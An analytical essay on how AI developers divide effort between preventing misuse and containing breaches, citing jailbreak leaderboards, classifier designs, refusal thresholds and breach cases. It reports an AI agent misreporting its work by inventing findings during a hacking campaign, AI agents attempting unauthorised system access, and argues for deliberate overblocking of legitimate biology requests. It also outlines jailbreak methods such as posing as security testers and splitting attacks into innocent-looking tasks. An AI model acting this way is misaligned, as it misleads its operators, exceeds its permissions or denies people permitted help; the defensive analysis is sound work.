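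*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a theorem with a similar threshold, in which a defender of a financial system divides a fixed budget between preventing attacks and detecting them. The defender funds both when the attacker's capability is below the threshold, and only prevention when it is above. This result depends on the assumption that detection can itself make the worst losses worse, and the threshold falls as that effect grows. A developer has little reason to think that noticing misuse makes a catastrophe more likely, so the theorem supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show that developers should give up on containment.

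Which attackers a developer should plan for depends on the harm. Most fraud probably comes from people of modest skill, and several ordinary layers work well against them. Someone trying to make a pathogen may be more persistent, and even a novice can copy an expert's published jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is especially serious because, once it is public, a novice faces roughly the same defences as an expert.

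### Other reasons to spread or concentrate effort

Besides the diminishing returns covered in the previous section, one reason to spread effort across layers is that people have different skills. A developer that employs virologists, software engineers and fraud investigators would waste much of what they know by assigning them all to one classifier. Spreading effort also protects a developer against its own mistakes. Even if good evidence suggests that one layer misses only 1% of attempts, a 5% chance that the evidence is badly wrong probably accounts for most of the risk.

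Different threats may also need different layers. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated an insurance assistant in which the model, a classifier on requests and a filter on answers together let through only 6% of direct attempts to override the model's instructions. The same three layers did nothing to stop employees from retrieving files they had no right to see. Only access control on the files reduced the share of those attempts that succeeded, from 100% to 2%. The figures are illustrative, but improving the other three layers would not help against this threat whatever the figures were.

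A weak layer can also slow an attacker down or give a warning. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) models a guarded site with two rings of sensors and notes that monitoring at the outer ring could inform the strategy at the inner one. An AI developer might similarly have a layer that catches only one harmful request in five but alerts a reviewer each time. If the requests are independent, an attacker who needs ten answers has an 89% chance of triggering at least one alert. This layer blocks few requests, but it may still be an excellent alarm if someone acts on the alert.

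A small budget is one reason to concentrate effort, as the previous section explained. Another is that some layers reduce risk much more than others for the same effort. During an epidemic, for example, approving a vaccine faster might do more good than a long list of weaker measures.

Complexity is another drawback of having many layers. Three layers form three pairs that might interact, and seven form 21. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the assembled stack refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard refused when tested alone. Two of the safeguards changed how the model produced its answers, which affected what the others had to judge. Complexity also makes it harder to argue convincingly that a system is safe, and each new component may have flaws that an attacker can exploit.

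Adding a safeguard layer can weaken the existing ones if they share the same staff. If a developer with twenty safeguard engineers assigns five to a new layer, only fifteen remain for the old ones, so the developer has to ask whether the new layer adds more protection than the old ones lose. Safety engineers might reject this choice between one strong layer and several weak ones, because in their field a second barrier is there for the times when even a very good first one fails, and adding it does not mean weakening the first. They are right if the second barrier has its own funding. Their point also applies to layers that already exist, so a developer should keep a layer that costs little to run and rarely blocks legitimate users, even if its failures overlap heavily with those of other layers.

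### Layers on a route, and routes to the same harm

The discussion so far has assumed that every attempt must pass the same layers, but an attacker can often choose between routes. A developer may offer a model through its own app, an interface for other companies' software and a trusted-access programme, and may also keep an older model available. An attacker succeeds by getting past every layer on any one of these routes.

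*Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) combines game theory with reliability analysis to study attacks on two kinds of system. A parallel system works as long as any of its components works, while a series system needs all of them. The layers on one route form a parallel system, because one working layer is enough to stop an attempt. The routes form a series system, because the defence fails if any one of them is open.

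This difference changes how the developer should divide its effort. On a single route, it can put all its effort into whichever layer is easiest to improve, since halving any layer's misses has the same effect. When there are several routes, it has to focus on the weakest one. Suppose 16% of serious attempts succeed through the app and 64% through the interface for other companies. The developer has six units of effort, each unit halves the success rate on one route, and the attacker picks the easier route.

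| Units on app, units on interface | Success through app | Success through interface | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 0.25% | 64% | 64% |
| 3, 3 | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 2, 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0, 6 | 16% | 1% | 16% |

Putting all six units of effort into the app would make it extremely hard to misuse but achieve nothing overall, because the interface would still be weaker. The best plan spends two units bringing the interface up to the app's standard and divides the other four equally between the two. The interface's four units can still all go to one layer, such as its classifier, if that layer is the easiest to improve.

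*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in a model with two sites. If the budget allows, the defender does best by making the expected loss equal at both. With a budget of 10 and equal losses, each site gets 5. If a successful attack on the second site does A times as much harm, the first should get (10 − ln A)/2, so the split is about 3.85 to 6.15 when A is 10. The shift is modest because each unit of defence removes about 63% of the remaining chance that an attack succeeds, so 2.3 extra units offset a tenfold difference in harm. If effort were less productive, the site with the larger loss would need a larger share.

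Some layers protect several routes at once. Refusal training, for instance, affects the model wherever people use it. In the example with two routes, six units spent on such a layer could halve both figures six times, leaving 0.25% and 1%. The attacker's best chance would then be 1%, compared with 4% under the best plan that treats the routes separately. Golalikhani and Zhuang's *Modeling Arbitrary Layers of Continuous-Level Defenses in Facing with Strategic Attackers* includes this kind of defence in a general model, where the defender can assign resources to any group of targets that are close together or work in similar ways. However, a shared layer can also be a common cause of failure. A jailbreak that defeats the refusal training may open every route, so the developer has good reason to put a different kind of layer behind it.

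Attackers can also move to a target outside the developer's control. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) finds that a modest defence may gain little against an attacker who picks the best target, because the attacker will move to another that is almost as valuable. If three targets are worth 100, 98 and 96 to the attacker, protecting the first reduces the attacker's gain by only 2. If they are worth 100, 50 and 25, protecting the first halves it. By the same reasoning, a developer achieves little by protecting a capability that a freely downloadable model nearly matches, and much more by protecting one that no other available model comes close to.

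A developer could miss these movements if it tested its defences with a fixed list of attacks. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models networks in which an attacker faces several controls at a time and can switch to another whenever one proves difficult. According to the paper, a defender can do very badly by assuming that attackers follow simple rules of thumb. A red team should therefore be free to switch between the app, the interface and older models, as a real attacker would. In the same model, the defender should not tighten the controls too far, because extreme settings delay attackers but heavily penalise legitimate users.

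## What does stronger prevention buy, and what does it cost?

Developers' preventive layers now differ enough for outsiders to measure the difference. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI systems, published results from running the same 1,500 attacks against four companies' leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 of the attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

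| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software, so they are more useful for ranking than as estimates of what an attack would actually cost. An attacker without the software would have to spend more, but one with an expert's judgement would probably spend less, since 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even random search needed only $24 in Grok's weakest subject.

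For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI calculated it from a search that found none, so the real cost may be far higher, but the failed search doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Timm and colleagues also used only attacks fixed in advance. They left out methods that revise an attack after each answer, which cost more to run but can work against the best-protected models. A cost of $14,200 is also not prohibitive, since the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has nearly $30,000 to spend.

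The test measures only whether the model gives a harmful answer. An answer had to be specific and relevant to count, but nobody checked whether it was correct. The automated grader missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The scores don't account for containment, such as closing the attacker's account an hour later. They also don't count false refusals, so a model that refused every request would have received a perfect score.

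Resistance to jailbreaks seems to come from engineering work, and more capable models don't acquire it automatically. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and that differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Testers still broke every system. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement.

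Prevention work may protect only the subjects it covers. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose.

### The running costs of a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design of Anthropic's safety classifiers, in which one classifier screened requests and another screened answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that followed a "constitution", a set of rules for what content to allow or block. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that this design added 23% to the computing power needed and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

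Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then compared a version of that design with three successors. Red-teamers asked each system eight dangerous questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
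| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier that needs more computation, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can be sensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first design in the table added about 23% to the computing bill, the last one adds less than 1%.

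The probe also provides some of the independence that layers often lack. Its scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and pairing it with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers did. A developer can therefore add a partly independent second layer without running a second base model.

The saving in computing power is better established than the gain in security. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the last system in about 198,000 attempts and roughly 1,700 hours of work. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four, but if attempts are independent, a system with that same rate would still show one or none about 12% of the time. No attack on the last system got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts working outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks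 for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Refusals have become much rarer on average. On a service with a billion requests a day, refusing 0.05% instead of 0.38% means 500,000 refusals a day instead of 3.8 million, nearly all presumably of harmless requests. But some users may still be refused often. If one request in a thousand comes from a biologist, and the classifier blocks half of those and nothing else, it refuses only 0.05% of all requests, yet the service is nearly useless to biologists. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to compare companies' safeguards. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless prompts.

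### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the developer has to decide how suspicious a request must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering it would do H units of harm if it is, and refusing it would cost the user c units if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when

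p × H > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + H)

In an example with invented numbers, a false refusal does 1 unit of harm and a successful request for help with a scam does 50. The developer should block anything with more than about a 2% chance of being such a request. If a successful malicious request about a pathogen does 100,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. The developer should then refuse these requests even if nearly 100,000 innocent people make them for every person who means harm.

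A developer may deliberately accept some false refusals as part of a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get past the model's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users.

A wider margin catches harmful requests that look more innocent than most. It also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. If the jailbreak shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly, the attacker gets answers from within the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, while more harmful material stays blocked. Anthropic believes that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026 were of this kind.

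In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on these safeguards, doubling the number of researchers and engineers on the problem. The safeguards also refused some legitimate requests. This became more common when Anthropic retrained a classifier to close one reported bypass, because the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A blocked user still gets an answer from a less capable model, which reduces c in the formula and so justifies a wider margin than an outright refusal would.

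It is hard to tell how much security the wider margin added. Fable 5 resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, but so did Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model with a smaller margin. Only a harder test could show a difference between them.

Anthropic was stricter still in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier needed further research, which would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The crude block let programmers and writers use the new model immediately, but a patient who wanted help reading a lab result had to use a weaker one.

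Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In August, it reported that the update had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. Users should now get answers to most everyday health questions and most questions from biology students. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

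The 85% reduction suggests that most of the original blocks did little for safety, unless the narrower classifier also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the narrower classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research requests with both good and bad uses, but does not report how often it misses them. FAR.AI's results do not resolve this, because Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before the change, so its clean record in biology was achieved with the broader classifier.

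Starting with a broad block and narrowing it later is still sensible when wrongly answering a request is much worse than wrongly refusing it. A developer can lift an unnecessary block with its next update, but it can't take back an answer about a pathogen. This reasoning holds only if the developer does narrow the block, because the harm to legitimate users grows every week it stays in place.

### Strict safeguards for a few subjects

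The formula for blocking also supports concentrating the strictest safeguards on a few subjects. If a developer applied the wide margin needed for pathogens to every subject, the model would be useless, and for most subjects the margin would prevent little harm. Focusing on a few subjects also makes better use of scarce experts. A few virologists can write careful rules about pathogens, but no team could do the same for every subject people ask about.

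Trusted access can reduce how much legitimate work strict safeguards block. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, and offers Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to several models with looser restrictions on biology.

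Vetting also makes a suspicious request from the public more likely to come from a criminal. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help writing code that exploits a software flaw, and ten of them are criminals. If 900 of the 990 legitimate users move to trusted access, criminals make up 10% of those who remain instead of 1%. The developer can then block the public's requests while refusing fewer legitimate users. This benefit disappears if criminals can pass the vetting as easily as professionals.

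One objection is that developers may draw the boundaries badly. In a companion post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, which it aims to block entirely;
- high-risk uses that are also part of security professionals' daily work, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in, which it also blocks for now;
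- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, which it mostly wants to allow but often blocks as part of the safety margin;
- benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, which it blocks only by mistake.

Many requests fit more than one of these groups, depending on who is asking. This is also true in other subjects. In medicine, for example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Timm and colleagues had pairs of specialists rate half of their test requests. The specialists partly disagreed about how harmful the chemistry and explosives requests were, because the same materials and methods have industrial uses.

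Strict safeguards also burden defenders. Anthropic expects to keep blocking professional break-in tests until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. Until then, a security team outside the trusted programmes has to use something weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Both points favour giving capable defenders early access, which requires faster vetting but not necessarily weaker safeguards for the public.

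A third difficulty is harm outside the chosen subjects. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or scams that involve no malicious software, although Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the topics they leave out. Other harms have no recognisable subject. Someone planning a shooting may ask how to get a gun without saying why, and that is an ordinary question. Timm and colleagues excluded requests like this from the part of their test that relied on technical content. A classifier that judges the content of one exchange can do little about such requests, so the developer has to rely more on patterns across an account.

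These objections apply more to particular boundaries and slow vetting than to concentrating strict safeguards on a few subjects. A developer that applied equally strict safeguards to every subject would have to draw many more boundaries, with fewer experts for each. Developers that concentrate strict safeguards still need ordinary ones for other subjects.

### When attackers can switch models

Attackers can turn to other models, so H in the blocking formula should count only the extra harm this model makes possible. H is lower when a comparable model is easy to misuse.

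An attacker's nearest alternative may be a competitor's product. In a May 2026 table, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 on its index of general capability. It scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, at 158.2, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. On this measure, an attacker who gave up on GPT-5.5 would lose less capability by moving to Gemini than to Kimi. General scores are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and an attacker may lose more by leaving Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than all three of these models.

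Attackers can switch between competing models, as they can between routes to one developer's model, but Anthropic can't repair Google's safeguards if those are the weakest. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,200 to $100,000 would stop only attackers who need something the other models can't do, or who don't think of trying them. This supports a common minimum standard, which FAR.AI has proposed. It is a poor reason for a developer to relax its own safeguards, because if every developer used the weakest competitor as an excuse, no model would have strong safeguards.

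Google and SpaceXAI can improve their safeguards with an update, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can permanently remove its safeguards. How long prevention keeps a capability from attackers therefore depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier in general capability by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

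AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it tested the models on fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The open models rarely refused the testers' requests, and the testers easily got past the refusals they met.

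It isn't clear whether the gap is still closing. Using a different measure, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a newer version, lagged by six to seven months in cyber capability. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability it saw in two closed models in April.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested another open model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. These results don't support the claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open models have closed the gap, which would leave little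 point in restricting the strongest closed ones. However, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping, so such models will be dangerous as soon as they are capable enough.

For any one model, then, prevention mostly delays misuse. If an open equivalent appears six months after release, a safeguard added two months after release misses a third of the period in which it could help. The value of the remaining time depends on how others use it. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 can find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, and those repairs remain useful afterward.

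The repairs can also help attackers for a while. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, by using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders may achieve less in a few months in biology, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare than a software update.

Some work on prevention remains useful after competitors catch up. A more efficient classifier design or a better method for producing training data can also protect the next model, which may again be ahead of the alternatives. Rules that fit only the current model lose their value much sooner. Developers should also shrink the safety margin around any capability that becomes widely available, because refusing it then prevents little harm but still burdens legitimate users. Anthropic already does this for software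 flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find and fix the rest.

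## What can still be contained after a safeguard is breached?

Once an attacker gets past every preventive layer, how much harm the developer can still stop depends mostly on how much more help the attacker needs.

Some attackers need only information, which the developer can't take back once the model has provided it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a scientist who used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The scientist accessed the model through an unauthorised reseller, and the work took about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist meant harm. But if the document had been dangerous, banning the account would not have retrieved it.

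Other attackers need continued access to the model. The same report describes an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. A fraud like this stops when the model stops responding, at least until the operator connects another one.

If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer can no longer control how people use the copies. A developer can partly contain distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic reports that it has disrupted covert distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. Closing their accounts stops them collecting more answers, but they can still train on the ones they already have.

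These kinds of breach don't correspond neatly to subjects. Another researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A ban in the first week would have prevented most of that help, but almost no ban could have come soon enough to prevent the help with the grant application.

### The ceiling on containment

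Suppose that harm builds up evenly over the D days for which an attacker wants to use the model, and that the developer cuts the attacker off after T days. Then

Share of harm prevented = 1 − T/D, or nothing if T is longer than D

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| What the attacker needs | Cut off after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
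| Help with a three-hour intrusion | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Help with a 30-day hacking campaign | over 99% | 97% | 67% |
| Three months' help with laboratory work | over 99% | 99% | 89% |
| The model's weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As long as the response time T is shorter than the attack's duration D, halving T halves the remaining harm, just as halving a classifier's miss probability would. Ending the 30-day campaign after five days instead of ten reduces the remaining harm from a third to a sixth. For the three-hour intrusion, however, cutting T from ten days to one doesn't reduce the harm at all. A developer that can't respond within three hours would do better to spend the money on preventing such intrusions.

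Harm rarely builds up so evenly. A hacker may copy the most valuable database on the first day, in which case the table overstates how much harm containment can prevent. Someone making a pathogen does no harm until the last step works, so a developer that withdraws its help on day 80 of 90 may still prevent the whole attack.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a slow threat of this sort, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards and novices already working on an attack begin to get the model's full help. Each attempt takes so long that the risk doesn't pass the developer's limit for three months, well beyond the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response. They warn that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The inputs were only example values, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract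 more attackers.

The share of harm that containment can prevent limits how much effort it deserves. If 90% of the expected harm from a threat comes from single answers, even instant containment of everything else would reduce the total by only 10%. Lowering a classifier's miss rate from 10% to 9% would reduce it by the same amount.

### Ten days in September 2025

To contain a breach, the developer has to notice it, confirm that it is real, cut off the attacker and repair the safeguard. The first three steps determine how much this attacker gets, and the repair determines how much others can get by the same method.

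Anthropic went through all four in the autumn of 2025. In mid-September it noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's operators got past the safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by using software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate separately. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

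The campaign went on for so long that Anthropic eventually noticed it. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have had little evidence to work with, so monitoring over time succeeded here, though late. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we don't know how long it took to notice. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and the authorities.

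The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy the account details, create a hidden account for later use and sort through what it had taken. The group also seems to have given other teams its access to some networks. Banning the group from Claude left that access in place, and only the victims could remove it.

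Ten days was far too slow to protect any one victim, but the bans may have protected organisations that the group hadn't yet broken into. Claude's errors probably also helped keep the number of intrusions small. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. All of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its response worked.

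Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on detecting such campaigns earlier. It made the case public on 13 November, about two months after noticing it. Other defenders can now consult an entry on the campaign in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report were just as fast. One group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But a campaign lasts much longer than an intrusion, so containment can come too late for the first victims and still prevent most of the harm. A lone political hacker spent a month attacking European parties, media and think tanks with Claude's help, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. If the hacker breached those 14 at an even pace, a cutoff after ten days would have protected about nine of them.

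### Noticing and confirming

Developers can notice misuse sooner by looking for patterns across many exchanges and by making it easy for outsiders to report what they see. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information among its sources of leads. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped Anthropic off about an account that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Tips like this shorten the response only if the developer has staff to check them promptly.

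Monitoring over time also requires records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The records also help with confirming and repairing, because investigators can see what an attacker asked for and which method worked. However, they won't include the start of a campaign that lasted longer than the retention period.

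This was a serious imposition on business customers, and Anthropic conceded that the policy "carries real costs". Some customers had negotiated zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the new rule overrode those agreements with no way to opt out. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, customers couldn't use Fable 5 until they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. Banks, hospitals and law firms have their own duties of confidentiality, so letting another company hold their data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts.

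Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The month before, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and answers. Anthropic said its replacement would protect privacy as much as zero retention does while still letting it police malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Under the new system, the records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

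Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with zero retention for their internal work. For everyone else, Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the default minimum retention period at 30 days, including for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in November 2026.

Letting customers review the warnings could make confirmation faster or slower. If a thief is using a company's account, the company can tell at once that the traffic isn't its own. But if the customer is misusing the model, or reselling access to people who are, the warning goes to the wrong person. Anthropic found a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide what its users, many of them virologists, were asking. Blocking classifiers still check every request under zero retention, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement from a customer that abuses it. Zero retention therefore mainly weakens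 Anthropic's ability to spot patterns that no single request reveals.

OpenAI has set itself a much shorter time limit for a different problem, worrying activity by its own AI agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors these agents during training and testing, for instance for attempts to get into systems they have no permission to use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting such activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

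Responding within an hour would be quick enough to interrupt a three-hour intrusion, but a developer could not easily promise that speed for misuse by its customers. OpenAI can pause its own experiment on suspicion and lose only some research time, whereas pausing a customer's account may halt a hospital's software. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses, compared with less than 1% for the least compute-intensive of Anthropic's classifier systems. The first half-hour starts only when the monitors detect something, which may be long after the activity began.

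### Cutting off the attacker

A ban takes effect immediately, but the attacker may soon return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised where its traffic came from. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities.

If a developer takes *a* days to find and close each account, and the attacker then needs *r* days to open another, the attacker has access for *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. With invented figures of ten days to close an account and three to replace it, that is 77%. Closing accounts within one day would reduce it to 25%, as would keeping the ten days but adding an identity check that makes each replacement take 30. A developer that doesn't make accounts hard to replace has to keep finding them very quickly to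 limit the attacker's access.

Identity checks can fail as well. One criminal group in Anthropic's report set up fake verification pages for other online services. Victims completed the real identity check through these pages, and the group took over the verified session. Identity checks also don't stop an attacker who uses a genuine customer's account. Companies connect their software to Claude with an API key, a kind of password, and criminals steal these keys to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. One group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and the political hacker used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign. To contain this kind of breach, the developer has to notice that the customer's traffic has changed, and it needs a contact at the customer who will replace the key the same day.

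### Repairing the safeguard

How fast a developer can repair a safeguard depends partly on how many examples of a new jailbreak it needs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggested that one might be enough. Their benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in code or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. For each strategy, they adapt the defence using a few successful attacks and then test it on new ones. Some of the new attacks use the same version of the strategy, and others use an unseen variant, such as Morse code if the examples used a simple letter-substitution cipher.

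The best of the five defences they tried was retraining a guard model that screens requests to the main model. One example per strategy is very little to train on, so they had another language model imitate each example, generating up to 1,000 similar attacks that asked for other harmful things. They then trained the guard on these and on harmless requests. Averaged over three main models, this cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for versions of the attacks the guard had seen and 93.6% for unseen variants. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

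Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly after Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep them at their original level. They acknowledge that this result may make the method look better than it is, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations.

The benchmark also skips the first two steps of containment, which are recognising a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out and obtaining the example. Its results therefore support the claim that repairs need few examples, but provide little evidence of how many days would pass between an attacker's first success and the repair.

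Developers now routinely make this kind of repair. Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and probes. But a quick repair can burden legitimate users more than the benchmark indicated, as it did when Anthropic closed the reported bypass in Fable 5.

Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might design attacks around them. Anthropic has seen something similar in ordinary computer security, where a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. An attacker could in principle test jailbreaks against a repaired classifier in the same way. Other attackers switch models instead, as the operator of the virologists' platform did by sending the requests that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model.

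### Should a developer assume that breaches will happen?

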